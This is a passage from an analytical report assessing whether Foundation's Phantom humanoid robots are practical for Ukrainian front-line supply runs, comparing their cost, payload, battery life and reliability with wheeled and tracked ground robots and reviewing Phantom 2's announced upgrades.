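LeBlanc's other main reason is that armies already own vast amounts of equipment designed for people. A humanoid could in principle use all of it, whereas other robots often need purpose-built attachments. His examples in The Independent are heavy machine guns, grenade launchers and Humvees, and he says a humanoid "really unlocks the entire U.S. military". On a supply run, the equivalents would be door handles, water cans, straps and truck tailgates.

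This depends on the Phantom's hands. Pathak told Koetsier that their fingers could at the time only open and close together, which is enough to pick up a large part and put it down. He said a robot needs the same range of movement as a human hand to use the world as people do, and Foundation was developing a second hand, driven by artificial tendons, for that purpose. In April, he told Business Insider that a dexterous, reliable and affordable hand was still the big engineering hurdle.

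A simple grip might be enough to pick up supplies, especially if the senders put a large handle on every package. But if an army packs its supplies to suit a robot, the robot no longer needs human hands, which weakens the argument for a human form. Buildings are a better reason for a human shape, because adapting every cellar and stairwell is much harder than adapting packages. The reported tests covered only one of the handling tasks LeBlanc has in mind, which was carrying supplies. None of the accounts describes a Phantom driving a vehicle or using a soldier's tools in Ukraine.

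### Looking like a person to a heat camera

According to The Independent's summary of LeBlanc's case, a Phantom's heat signature also resembles a person's, which may confuse enemy surveillance. Many drones carry thermal cameras, which show warm objects against a cooler background. At long range a person appears as only a few bright pixels, so a warm, upright, walking robot might well look the same. The enemy could then waste drones on robots or misjudge how many soldiers hold a position.

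The feature gives no measurement to support the thermal resemblance, and none of the reported tests involved it. The resemblance may not hold up close, because blood carries heat to the whole surface of a human body, while a robot is warmest around its motors, battery and computers. Pathak also boasted to Koetsier that the Phantom's joints give off very little heat, which is good for endurance but makes the robot look less like a person in thermal imaging.

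The bigger problem on a supply run is that the Phantom looks human. Drone crews hunt people, and if they mistake the robot for a soldier, they could follow it to the entrance of the shelter. Looking human would be useful in a decoy, but a heated dummy could do that job for a tiny fraction of $150,000. For fetching supplies, Foundation would do better to make the Phantom as hard to see as possible.

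## The sceptics' case: wheeled and tracked robots already do this work

In November 2026 Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,769 supply and evacuation missions, more than a thousand a day. Most of them are carts on wheels or tracks. They carry the food, water and ammunition that Foundation wants the Phantom to carry, cross the same ground watched by drones, and cost a small fraction as much. A sceptic can therefore agree with Foundation about the danger of supply runs and still argue that the work doesn't require a robot with legs.

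### How Ukraine uses ground robots

Ukraine invested heavily in ground robots during 2025 and 2026 because ordinary vehicles could not operate in the kill zone. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that almost every brigade now has a company or battalion that operates these robots. Most trips are simple deliveries. Some robots evacuate wounded soldiers on the return journey or on a separate trip, and others scout, lay or clear mines, launch aerial drones or attack Russian positions.

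Ukraine's use of these robots has grown quickly. They carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January, 14,059 in May and 25,136 in August, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly count first passed 30,000 in October, and the total from January to November was 203,019. The 80% figure in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) is a battalion commander's estimate for one large formation, the Third Army Corps. Other formations may rely on robots much less.

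Units have a good reason to log these missions, because each verified success earns them "e-points" to spend on equipment in Brave1's online marketplace. Brave1 specialists check each mission after it is logged in Delta, the military's battlefield software. The checks should limit exaggeration, but the system records only successes, so the figures don't show how often a ground robot breaks down, gets stuck or is blown up on the way. They also don't show how much each robot carried.

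Foundation's account of the Phantom has the same gap. But Ukrainian brigades depend on these deliveries and have kept sending ground robots in growing numbers, while no humanoid has a comparable record.

### Three experts who doubt the human form

Melanie Sisson, of the foreign policy programme at Brookings, a Washington think tank, objects to the cost and complexity of humanoids. She told The Next Web that Ukraine has shown that "we need the ability to adapt rapidly and manufacture quickly and cheaply." Giving a robot a human shape makes both harder.

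Low cost matters because both sides destroy ground robots in large numbers. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, also reports a separate, lower tally from the Ukrainian General Staff of 3,213 since 2022. The two figures conflict if they count the same thing, but either one means Russia has lost thousands of robots. Ukraine says these losses force Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs instead. An army that can't replace its robots quickly therefore ends up risking soldiers on work the robots were meant to do.

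Makers of complicated machines also find it hard to match the pace of change. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 67 new ground-robot models for military use in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press. None walked on two legs. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make robotic platforms, eWeek reports, so if Russian drone crews find a weakness in one design, a brigade can switch to another.

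Complexity affects reliability as well as price, because the Phantom needs all of its roughly 20 motors to work. If each motor had a 99 percent chance of lasting a week at the front, an invented figure, a cart with four motors would have a 96 percent chance of keeping them all working that week, compared with 82 percent for a robot with 20. The gap widens as conditions get worse. A walking robot may also fall over if it loses a motor, whereas a cart stays upright.

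Toby Walsh, who is chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubts that humanoids will be the first robots to take over from soldiers. He expects machines that fly, run on tracks or travel underwater to do so earlier. He told The Next Web that expecting "humanoid terminator-style robots" might be a science-fiction trope. His prediction is about war in general, but events in Ukraine fit it well. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only aerial drones and ground robots for the first time. Walsh's prediction is about which machines will come first, so humanoids could still find a narrower use later.

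Dean Fankhauser, of the robotics advisory firm Robozaps, said in a BBC report republished by Hiru News that four-legged robots cross ground faster and that today's commercial humanoids barely manage warehouse packing. Warehouses have level floors, good lighting and no gunfire, so a robot that struggles in one is a poor candidate for a shelled village.

Fankhauser isn't hostile to military robots. Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* notes that he also said militaries were clearly interested in humanoids and cited a US Army contest for machines that could support soldiers. In *Humanoid Robots in Military and Defense*, a post on his company's blog, Fankhauser (2026) described 2026 as the year defence robotics moves from prototypes to large-scale purchasing. He therefore has little reason to play down what humanoids can do, which makes his doubts more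 persuasive.

### The cost of carrying 200 kilograms

The MK-1 costs about $150,000 and can carry 20 kilograms, or about $7,500 per kilogram of payload. It would need ten trips to deliver 200 kilograms.

Euromaidan Press reports that by mid-2026 Ukraine's forces had received 1,028 ground robots worth $11.7 million through DOT-Chain Defense, an official purchasing platform. That averages about $11,400 each, so one MK-1 costs as much as 13 of them. This average is the best available price, but a fair comparison would need the price and payload of a specific Ukrainian cargo robot. The average probably covers several types of robot, and Euromaidan Press gives no payload.

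The average ground robot would be as poor a bargain as the MK-1 only if it could carry no more than about 1.5 kilograms. Any robot that delivers ammunition or evacuates casualties must carry far more.

The table shows two assumed payloads for the ground robot, one equal to the MK-1's and one of 100 kilograms. The second is about the weight of a soldier in light kit, which a robot must be able to carry to evacuate the wounded.

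| | Phantom MK-1 | Average ground robot, carrying 20 kg | Average ground robot, carrying 100 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $150,000 | $11,400 | $11,400 |
| Price per kilogram of payload | $7,500 | $570 | $114 |
| Trips to deliver 200 kg | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Extra trips are expensive because each one exposes the robot to drone attack again. If a robot has a 5 percent chance of being destroyed on each trip, ten trips with an MK-1 would cost an average of $75,000 in lost robots, compared with about $1,140 for two trips with the 100-kilogram ground robot. The 5 percent figure is also invented, but the ratio of roughly 66 to 1 would be the same at any loss rate if both robots faced equal danger on each trip and the army replaced every loss.

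The MK-1's payload is uncertain. *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese article on Foundation's partnership with the chipmaker AMD, lists 40 kilograms for both arms together. With that payload, the MK-1 would cost $3,750 per kilogram and need five trips. A ground robot at the average price would have to carry about three kilograms to match that cost per kilogram, so the conclusion hardly changes.

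These sums leave out the costs of operators, repairs, batteries and transport. Including them would probably not help the MK-1's case much, since it has more parts to repair and would need more trips, but no source gives running costs for either kind of robot.

### What the different Phantom prices refer to

Four figures for the price or cost of a Phantom are in circulation, and they don't describe the same thing:

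- About $150,000 is the price that Militarnyi gives for one MK-1.
- About $100,000 a year is the lease for an industrial robot, according to 刘. It is a price for factories, where the robot comes back undamaged at the end of the shift. A leasing company would hardly accept the same terms for a robot that drones were likely to destroy.
- $300,000 is what Pathak said governments would pay to buy a robot for carrying materials and reconnaissance. 刘 describes these robots as still in development, so the figure probably refers to a military version of Phantom 2.
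- Under $20,000 is a long-term goal for the cost of each robot, reported in The Business Standard's *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?*. It appears to mean what Foundation would spend on building one, and a customer would presumably pay more.

The $300,000 figure strengthens the sceptics' case, since it would buy 26 ground robots at the average Ukrainian price. Even if Phantom 2 can carry the 91-kilogram maximum that InternetUA gives, it would cost about $3,300 per kilogram of load at that price. Pathak also says a simpler design has halved the cost of Phantom 2's materials and parts. If both statements are right, Foundation hasn't passed the saving on to government buyers. Military versions may need extra protection, support and testing, which could explain some of the difference, but Foundation hasn't published a breakdown.

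The argument would change considerably if Foundation reached its $20,000 price goal. At that price, a robot with the MK-1's 20-kilogram payload would cost $1,000 per kilogram of capacity, which would still make it a poor way to move supplies along a road. But it would cost less than two average ground robots, and a brigade could reasonably keep one for the few jobs that wheeled robots couldn't do.

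To reach that cost, Foundation would have to make robots in very large numbers, which would spread the cost of tooling and design over more of them. Its target is up to 40,000 a year by the end of 2027, The Business Standard reports. In July, Pathak promised that a factory able to make 5,000 a year would be ready by October 2026, and that work on another, for 50,000 a year, would start in early 2027. By late October the company was paying wages late, so an army should not count on either the volume or the low cost.

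### Where wheels have to stop

Foundation's best reply is that price per kilogram only matters if the robot can reach the destination. A cart that can't get down a cellar staircase can't deliver supplies to the soldiers below. Bondar made this argument for a human shape, citing stairwells, ladders and narrow corridors.

The mission count doesn't rule out a need for legged robots. Units send ground robots where they expect them to get through, and the figures include only successful trips. A position that no wheeled or tracked robot could reach would not appear in them, even if soldiers there went out for supplies every day. The Third Army Corps estimate that robots handle about 80 percent of the work doesn't rule it out either. The remaining 20 percent might include places that need legs, but it could just as easily reflect a shortage of robots, bad weather or jammed radio links. Kupriianov,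 the commander who gave the estimate, is not on record as breaking it down.

Wheeled robots also get stuck on open ground. A photograph published by UNITED24 Media shows soldiers helping a ground robot that had driven onto sand near the road between Kramatorsk and Druzhkivka on 12 November. Anyone who frees a stuck robot is exposed to the same drones as someone fetching supplies. But sand is also difficult for a heavy two-legged robot, so incidents like this don't necessarily favour the Phantom.

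The reply is strongest for the last stretch of a supply run, when the cart has to stop short of the shelter. A humanoid adds very little if the cart can reach the door, because a soldier can unload it from inside or with only seconds outside. But if rubble or a collapsed trench keeps the cart 50 metres away, a walking robot could save someone a dangerous trip. Nobody has published how many Ukrainian positions are like that, and the Phantom's usefulness depends more on that number than on its price.

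Four-legged robots compete to fill the same gap. They can climb stairs and step over obstacles, and they are easier to keep upright than a humanoid. The robot dogs that AFP described in Ukraine in 2024 carried up to seven kilograms, so they would need 29 trips to move 200 kilograms, against ten for the MK-1. This gives the humanoid a real advantage over small robot dogs, but a larger four-legged machine could narrow it, and wouldn't need hands if someone loaded its back at the drop point.

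The sceptics are right about ordinary supply runs. A humanoid could plausibly help only by finishing routes that wheeled or tracked robots can't complete, and Foundation has yet to show that the Phantom can do even that.

### The Brave1 grants for humanoid robots

Ukraine's government sees enough promise in humanoids to put some money into them. Gwara Media's *Ukraine to hold grant competition for developing humanoid robots for Ukrainian military* reported the plan on 2 July 2026, after Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, described it to Militarnyi. Foundation's supporters could reasonably point out that the country with the most experience of ground robots has decided wheeled and tracked machines may not be enough.

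The programme is small and its requirements are loose. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said only that Brave1 would "soon announce" the competitions. Humanoid robots share a fund of more than 100 million hryvnias with aerial buggies, laser air defence, Ukrainian-made radars and ways to counter glide bombs, and the ministry didn't say how much was for humanoids. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new grant list reads like map of war* puts the total at over $2.4 million, which would buy about 210 ground robots at the average price.

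Brave1's regular grants run from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias per project, depending on how ready the technology is for use. If the same ceiling applied to humanoids, the largest grant would be about $190,000, a little more than the price of one MK-1. That could pay for all or part of a prototype, but not a fleet.

The ministry's announcement gives no required payload, runtime, speed or price for the robots. Hrytseniuk said that the first robots would be simpler and later ones more complex, and dev.ua quotes him as saying that the programme is "focused exclusively on defense needs". Euromaidan Press describes the intended machines as two-legged robots for places without satellite positioning and under electronic attack, where a robot might end up in rubble or a flooded trench. That list of problems seems sensible, but it is the outlet's description, not a published specification.

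The stated purpose is also broader than fetching supplies. In *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots to help Armed Forces*, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov spoke of using technology to hold the first line and protect the soldiers on it. He didn't say that carrying boxes would serve that purpose, though a humanoid might help that way.

Euromaidan Press wrote that the grant reflects the MK-1's limitations and that developers may begin with simpler platforms because of them, but it quotes no official giving that reason. Brave1 also started with simple versions of other technologies, including aerial drones and ground robots, and this practice could explain Hrytseniuk's preference without reference to the Phantom. Gwara Media mentions the Phantoms only as background and dates their delivery to 13 March, although Foundation says it shipped them in February.

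The grants are for Ukrainian developers, so they aren't an order for Foundation's robots, and a successful project could become a competitor. They also don't commit the army to using humanoids. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, concluded that battlefield conditions favour much simpler machines that factories can mass-produce. Ukraine's spending supports this conclusion, since purchases of ground robots through DOT-Chain Defense alone came to almost five times the value of the whole fund that humanoids have to share.

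## What held the MK-1 back

The MK-1 had serious weaknesses even on the last few dozen metres of a supply run, where a walking robot is most useful. In May, a CNBC report summarised by Ukrinform said the robot could carry only about 20 kilograms, was not waterproof, and had too little battery life for use at scale. In June, a BBC report republished by Hiru News added that it had weak hands and could not get up after a fall. Some of these are ordinary engineering gaps, but nobody in robotics has yet solved the problem of handling unfamiliar situations.

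### Battery life

CNBC's description implies that the MK-1 had an inadequate battery, but the BBC's reporter wrote that the MK-1 on show in San Francisco had none. A picture caption on Foundation's specification page places batteries in the robot's upper torso. Pathak said in 2025 that the Phantoms in a car factory ran on mains power.

These descriptions could all be accurate if the robots differed. Pathak said around ten had been rolled out so far, according to *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026), and Humanoid.Guide's *Phantom MK1* classes the model as a prototype. With so few machines, one may have a battery and another a cable, so the robot the BBC saw is a poor guide to the two that Foundation says it sent to Ukraine. Nobody has published a battery capacity or runtime for those two.

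A simple division gives the runtime of any electric robot:

runtime (hours) = battery energy (watt-hours) ÷ average power (watts)

Humanoids use power even when standing still. A cart can stop its motors and stay where it is, but a humanoid standing with bent knees has to keep its motors pushing to stay up. A motor turns current into heat even when it is only holding a weight in place, and the heat grows with the square of the torque. Some gearboxes have enough friction to hold a load without power, but the MK-1's joints turn under less than one newton-metre of torque, so the robot would collapse if its power failed.

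Walking is harder still, because one leg at a time bears almost the whole weight. If 75 of the robot's 80 kilograms rest on one bent knee and the weight acts 10 centimetres behind the joint, the knee has to supply about 74 newton-metres of torque, nearly half the peak Foundation lists for the legs. Adding 20 kilograms of supplies along the same line would raise the torque to 93 newton-metres and increase the heat lost in the motor by about 60 percent.

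No source gives the MK-1's power draw, but that of its successor, Phantom 2, is a rough guide. Antipov (2026) reports in *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов* that Phantom 2 runs for four to six hours on 3 kilowatt-hours, an average of 500 to 750 watts.

Suppose an MK-1 drew the same power and had to fetch supplies from a drop point 5 kilometres away:

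- Walking 10 kilometres at its top speed of 6.1 kilometres an hour would take 1 hour 38 minutes.
- An hour's wait at the drop point would bring the trip to 2 hours 38 minutes.
- The robot would use between 1.3 and 2 kilowatt-hours.

Real terrain and a real load would slow the robot. At half the speed, the trip would last 4 hours 17 minutes and use 2.1 to 3.2 kilowatt-hours, which might exhaust even Phantom 2's battery. Lithium batteries also deliver less energy below freezing. A bigger battery helps only up to a point, because the legs have to carry it, and at a typical 200 watt-hours per kilogram, 3 kilowatt-hours weigh about 15 kilograms.

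A small generator makes 2 kilowatt-hours from roughly a litre of petrol, which is little fuel for delivering 20 kilograms of supplies. On a trip to a drop point 50 metres away, the robot would walk for about a minute and use about 12 watt-hours, a fraction of a laptop battery's capacity. Poor battery life therefore rules out the long walk across the kill zone but hardly matters for these short trips, provided the robot can sit in the shelter with its motors off between them.

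Robert Griffin, the IHMC humanoid researcher, told the BBC that runtime is a problem "plaguing every humanoid company", because walking and moving joints take so much power. He said the six-hour runtime Pathak was promising for the next model would be "very impressive".

### Payload

Most reports put the MK-1's payload at 20 kilograms, but in April 2026 Foundation's own page gave both 20 and 40 kilograms. The page lists each specification twice, and payload is the only one for which the two entries differ. Antipov gives 23 to 27 kilograms for the first model, while Tangermann gives up to 80 pounds (36 kilograms) for the company's robots without specifying a model.

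Some of the disagreement over payload may come from whether the figure covers one arm or both. Holding 20 kilograms in one hand, 60 centimetres out from the shoulder, takes about 118 newton-metres, and Foundation lists 119 for the shoulder. Two arms could hold 40 kilograms at the same reach, which is the figure the Chinese report gave for both arms together. The match could be a coincidence, and the calculation leaves out the weight of the arm itself. Either way, a payload figure means little unless the maker also says how the robot holds the load.

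The robot may not be able to carry as much over broken ground as its arms can hold, so 20 kilograms is the safer figure for a supply run. RBC-Ukraine judged that too little for meaningful battlefield logistics. One trip would bring a day's water for five soldiers drinking three litres each, with 5 kilograms left for food, ammunition and batteries. That would be useful to a small position, but the robot would have to make the trip every day.

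### Water and dust

Pathak's stated goal is to build "superhero" robots for harsh environments, according to RoboHorizon's *Foundation Robotics Tests Humanoid Bots in Ukraine For 'Defense'* (2026), but the MK-1 is neither waterproof nor dustproof. The "sealed electric design" advertised on Foundation's page probably refers to maintenance rather than weatherproofing, because the phrase appears in a comparison with the running costs of hydraulic machines.

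Humanoids are hard to seal because every joint is a gap between two moving parts, often with wires running across it. Grit wears the gears and water can short-circuit the electronics. A tight rubber seal closes the gap but adds friction, and the MK-1 seems to need very low-friction joints to control force. Sealing the body also traps heat from the motors. A loose waterproof cover might protect a prototype from a rain shower, but it wouldn't keep water out in a flooded trench.

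The robot relies only on cameras to measure distance, so a single splash of mud across the visor could also leave it unable to locate the ground.

Soldiers need supplies in all weather, and some of the safest times to deliver them are during rain, fog or snow, which hinder small drones. An unsealed robot would have to stay indoors at those times.

### Falls and joints

Phantoms crashed to the floor during TIME's visit to Foundation's headquarters in late February, and the founders didn't flinch, according to The Independent. This suggests they were used to such falls.

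A standing humanoid carries its weight high above a small base. If its centre of mass is a metre above the ground, an uncorrected lean almost triples every third of a second. Foundation lists a joint response time of under 10 milliseconds, which should be fast enough to react. Deciding where to put a foot to stop the fall, and whether the ground there will hold, is harder.

A fall can damage the robot and injure people nearby. If a rigid body 1.8 metres tall topples over, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second (26 kilometres an hour), and the MK-1's cameras are in its head. A robot that crumples lands more gently, but its joints absorb more of the shock. Prahlad Vadakkepat of the National University of Singapore told TIME that people know how to fall without hurting a baby beside them, and asked whether a humanoid could do the same. Soldiers in a cramped dugout would have little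 room to avoid 80 kilograms of falling steel and plastic.

The MK-1 can't get back up after a fall. To stand, a robot has to detect how it is lying, roll over, get its hands or knees underneath it and push. The MK-1's weak hands would make that difficult even with the right software. A fall therefore ends a supply run even if nothing breaks, and a robot that falls in the entrance to a shelter could block it.

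There is less evidence about the joints. On its page, Foundation promises "low wear & tear" and "very high uptime" but gives no test hours or failure rate. A 10-kilometre round trip in 60-centimetre steps means more than 8,000 landings on each leg, and each landing sends a jolt back through the gears. The MK-1's joints should cope fairly well with this, since they give under load. Later reports that the robot needed "stronger joints" don't specify whether the gears broke, the motors overheated or the limbs couldn't lift enough.

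### Hands

The MK-1's wrists limit what its hands can carry, even at the 20 newton-metres of torque that Foundation lists for them. When two hands share a 20-kilogram crate, each supports about 98 newtons. The wrists can keep the crate level only if that weight acts within about 20 centimetres of each joint. A water can with a handle avoids most of this torque because it hangs straight down from the fingers.

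In July, visitors watched the MK-1 fail to finish loading mortar shells in 15 minutes, according to Focal News. Foundation itself had chosen to demonstrate this task. Loading a mortar takes more precise aim than picking up a box, so the failure doesn't prove that the robot couldn't fetch supplies. But a shell, which is rigid and always the same shape, may be easier to handle than a supply drop such as a torn sack in a puddle. The failure came two months after Pathak told CNBC that the Ukraine testing had proved the robot's potential for supply pickups.

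Doors are another obstacle. Fankhauser told the BBC that today's commercial humanoids still can't open them. Soldiers could leave a door open for the robot, but that would also let drones in.

### Coping with the unexpected

Griffin mainly doubts that robots can handle situations that differ from their training examples. He gave the example of a robot that jumps through a window without knowing its height, lands on rough ground and must immediately find its way around an unfamiliar building. He added that human soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads.

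Supply runs involve less dramatic surprises, such as a crate that has landed on its side or a new shell crater across the path. A soldier steps around the crater without thinking, but Cortex has to detect it, determine that the old plan no longer works and find a new one. Each of these steps can fail.

Griffin's opinion is worth taking seriously because he knows this technology and is not against it. His laboratory spun out a company that Foundation later bought for part of its core technology, and he sees value in using humanoids to reduce risk to soldiers. He told the BBC that Foundation was setting its engineers "extremely hard challenges" that they would either meet or fail.

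Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the gap between what the market expects and what the technology can do is "a decade or even more". *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles in ways that robots still can't match. That weakens the idea that a human-shaped robot can go wherever a person can, since much of that ability depends on judgement and balance.

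Teleoperation partly solves this problem because an operator wearing the headset can see a crater and steer around it. The MK-1 could therefore handle far more unexpected situations under remote control than on its own, as long as the radio link held.

### Radio jamming and capture

RAND ranks the electromagnetic environment as the second major obstacle for ground robots, after terrain. Jamming drowns out the operator's signal with noise, while spoofing sends the robot a false signal that it mistakes for a real one. Foundation hasn't said what the MK-1 does when it loses contact. It could stop and wait, but its battery would run down. Carrying on alone would mean depending on the software that Griffin doubts.

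Journalists have also raised the risk of capture, since a humanoid that had mapped the inside of a shelter might hold that map in its memory. The TIME feature raised the possibility that an enemy could hijack a whole fleet through hidden software weaknesses.

None of this came from the tests. TIME was discussing military robots in general. Militarnyi listed jamming, spoofing and capture as common limitations of humanoids, but readers could easily mistake these for findings because the article's headline is about what testing in Ukraine shows. No published account describes a Phantom losing its signal or falling into Russian hands.

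### Which limits the tests revealed

Most of the MK-1's limits were public before February 2026 or within weeks of the reported shipment. Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) listed the payload as 44 pounds (20 kilograms) three months beforehand.

| Limit | Early public evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | CNET's hands-on session | October 2025 |
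| Payload of 20 kg | Electronics360 | November 2025 |
| Simple grip | Pathak's interview with Koetsier | November 2025 |
| Battery life and waterproofing | Planned upgrades in the TIME feature | March 2026 |
| Inability to get up | BBC report | June 2026 |
| Joint strength | Antipov and InternetUA | November 2026 |

Only the last two rows list problems that Foundation could plausibly have discovered in Ukraine, and it may already have been concerned about the joints. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, wrote in an undated profile that Foundation planned to release Phantom 2 "by 2026" with redesigned actuators, the motor-and-gear units that drive the joints. The wording suggests that Sacra wrote the profile before the trip.

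The claim that Foundation learned something new from the tests appeared when the company presented Phantom 2 in November. InternetUA wrote on 24 November that the Ukrainian trials had shown a need for fall recovery, stronger joints and longer runtime. It took its story from RBC-Ukraine, which cited Foundation's website. Antipov had published a similar list a day earlier, saying that "field tests" had revealed the main shortcomings and linking those words to an article on the technology site Interesting Engineering. Neither version is based on a test report.

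Unlike the other version, Antipov's doesn't say that the field tests took place in Ukraine. Foundation had tried Phantoms in factories and dockyards, and Pathak has also spoken of "deployments with the Air Force", according to Tangermann. Any of these could have exposed weak joints or a short runtime. If Craig Smith is right that the two robots never crossed the border, the lessons must have come from somewhere else. The crashes at headquarters were reason enough to want a robot that could get up by itself.

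## What Phantom 2 was meant to fix and what has been delivered

Foundation unveiled Phantom 2 on 18 November 2026, about seven months later than it first promised. If the announced specifications are right, the new robot can carry far more than the MK-1, run for longer and work in the rain. The launch reports describe no new hands, though, and the new control software may not be ready. Foundation plans to start production in early 2027, but it has had trouble paying its staff.

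### The promises from March to July

In March, the TIME feature in The Independent said that Phantom 2 was due in April with waterproofing, larger batteries and a payload of 175 pounds (79 kilograms). Phantom 2 did not launch in April, and Foundation's product page that month described only the MK-1.

In May, according to Ukrinform's summary of the CNBC interview, Pathak promised "superhuman abilities" and double the payload, and said the new robot would go to Ukraine within the year. Doubling the payload would match Foundation's March promise only if the MK-1 could carry 40 kilograms, the higher of the two figures on its page. Doubling the usual figure of 20 kilograms would give barely half the promised payload. Pathak also hoped to have robots at the front with the US military within 12 to 18 months, or between late May and late November 2027.

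In June, the BBC report in Hiru News described two more promises: a runtime of about six hours and the ability to get up after a fall. Humanoid.guide reported the same month that a new version of Cortex was in development.

In July, Foundation agreed to use processors from the chipmaker AMD. A robot that runs its software on its own processors can keep working when jamming cuts the radio link. But the processors share a battery with the motors. If they drew a hypothetical 100 watts, they would account for 13 to 20 percent of Phantom 2's average power use. It isn't clear whether the robot that Foundation showed in November already had AMD chips.

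### What Foundation unveiled in November

이 (2026) reports in *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* that Phantom 2 is about 183 centimetres tall, weighs about 88 kilograms, can carry up to 90 kilograms and runs for four to six hours on a charge of its 3-kilowatt-hour battery. Antipov adds that the payload figure applies to loads held close to the body.

The table compares these specifications with the MK-1's limits and the earlier promises.

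| MK-1 limit | Promise | Announced specification | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload of about 20 kg | 79 kg (March); double the MK-1's (May) | About 90 kg, held close to the body | Company recordings of tests on a rig |
| Short battery life | Larger batteries (March); about six hours (June) | 3 kWh; four to six hours, less at full load | No runtime test reported |
| No protection from water or dust | Waterproofing (March) | IP67 | Company recordings with water and dust |
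| Unable to get up after a fall | Recovery from falls (June) | A design priority, but not a listed feature | None reported |
| Weak joints | Redesigned actuators (undated) | Smaller, stronger modules, replaceable on site | No endurance test reported |
| Weak hands | A tendon-driven hand in development (2025) | No new hand mentioned | None reported |
| Trouble with unfamiliar situations | A new version of Cortex (June) | Cortex II, which learns some tasks from 60 demonstrations | Company statements only |

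All the evidence in the last column comes from Foundation. Antipov found no independent test showing that the robot can carry its maximum load in bad weather. A rig test can show that the arms and frame are strong enough to hold a weight, but not that the robot can walk over rubble with it. The company also chooses which attempts to film and publish.

### Payload and runtime

In its 7 December announcement, Foundation Future Industries gives Phantom 2's payload as "a sustained 200 pounds" (91 kilograms) and calls the robot the world's strongest humanoid for its size. At that payload, Phantom 2 could deliver 200 kilograms of supplies in three trips, whereas the MK-1 would need ten.

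The condition that the load stays close to the body matters because the load weighs as much as the robot. With a 90-kilogram crate 40 centimetres in front of its ankles, Phantom 2 would have to shift its own weight back about the same distance, which would make walking very difficult. It could probably manage a sack held against its chest.

Picking up a load from the ground is harder than holding one, because a crate usually sits in front of the robot's feet and is furthest from its body as the lift starts. Phantom 2's limit at a drop point is therefore probably well below 90 kilograms, unless soldiers load it by hand. Foundation hasn't published a separate figure for lifting from the ground.

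The legs might be strong enough for the claimed payload. If the robot stood on one bent leg with the weight acting 10 centimetres behind the knee, a full load would require about 170 newton-metres of torque, slightly more than the MK-1's listed peak of 160. Antipov reports that Pathak claims the new joint modules are about a quarter more compact and perform more than one and a half times as well. If "perform" refers to torque, the peak would be at least 240 newton-metres, and the payload claim is plausible. The knee motor would still give off more than four times as much heat as without the load.

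That extra heat drains the battery. Antipov notes that the robot won't run as long at maximum load, but gives no figure. The full load doubles the total weight, so if power use rose in proportion, the runtime would fall to roughly two or three hours. A buyer shouldn't expect the robot to carry 90 kilograms for six hours.

Two hours would still cover many short supply runs, but a small 1-kilowatt generator would need at least three hours to refill the battery.

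### Weatherproofing and repairs

IP67 is a more useful promise than "waterproof" because it refers to a standard test. The 6 means no dust gets in, and the 7 means the equipment survives half an hour under up to a metre of water. A robot that met this rating could work in the rain and wade through a flooded trench. Antipov writes that the rating covers both the body and the mechanisms, but the published accounts include no laboratory certificate.

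The rating also doesn't measure how long the seals last. Walking rubs the joint seals thousands of times on a long trip, and grit may wear them down until they leak.

Soldiers can replace a damaged joint module on site if they have the right spare, which is practical for a machine with so many motors. The repair could compromise the weatherproofing, because whoever fits the new module has to restore a watertight seal, perhaps in a muddy dugout. Replaceable modules also don't help when a robot breaks down halfway to the drop point.

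### Falls and hands

Foundation promised in June that Phantom 2 would get up after a fall, but it isn't clear that the robot can. Antipov says only that the engineers paid special attention to this ability. Neither he nor the December announcement lists it as a feature. According to InternetUA, the new model "partly" fixes the earlier problems with battery life, weather protection and heavy loads.

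Fall recovery may matter more than any other item in the table, because without it soldiers may have to go outside to retrieve the robot whenever it falls. Phantom 2 is 8 kilograms heavier than the MK-1, so it would be harder to drag back.

Antipov describes a nearly complete redesign of the mechanisms that move the arms and legs, but doesn't mention new fingers or wrists. If Phantom 2 has roughly the same hands as the MK-1, it will be much better at carrying supplies than at picking them up. Those hands might be good enough for a sack with strong handles, but would not be for the range of military tools and weapons that LeBlanc wanted a humanoid to use.

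### Cortex II

Cortex II is meant to make Phantom easier to train. According to Antipov, it learns by watching people, so an operator can show it a task a few times instead of programming each movement. Pathak says 60 demonstrations are enough for some tasks. According to the December announcement, the software also understands its surroundings and takes instructions in plain language.

Phantom's earlier Cortex already learned from examples, according to Ratopati's *Foundation Robotics Develops 'Phantom' Humanoid Robot for Military and Civilian Use*, so the improvement appears to be that teaching a new task takes less work.

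Developers typically train such systems by recording a person doing the task and adjusting a neural network until it produces similar movements from similar camera images. The method works well while the robot's situation stays close to the recorded examples. If the robot drifts slightly off the demonstrated path, its camera images become less familiar to the network, so its next movement is likely to be worse and take it further off. Developers can reduce the problem by including examples of people correcting mistakes.

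Sixty demonstrations can't cover many rare events. If a fallen beam blocked the path on one trip in a hundred, there would be a 55 percent chance that none of 60 demonstrations under real front-line conditions included a beam. Demonstrations in a tidy laboratory would almost certainly leave it out. Cortex's world model might still help the robot cope, but Foundation has published no success rates for Cortex II on new tasks or in new places.

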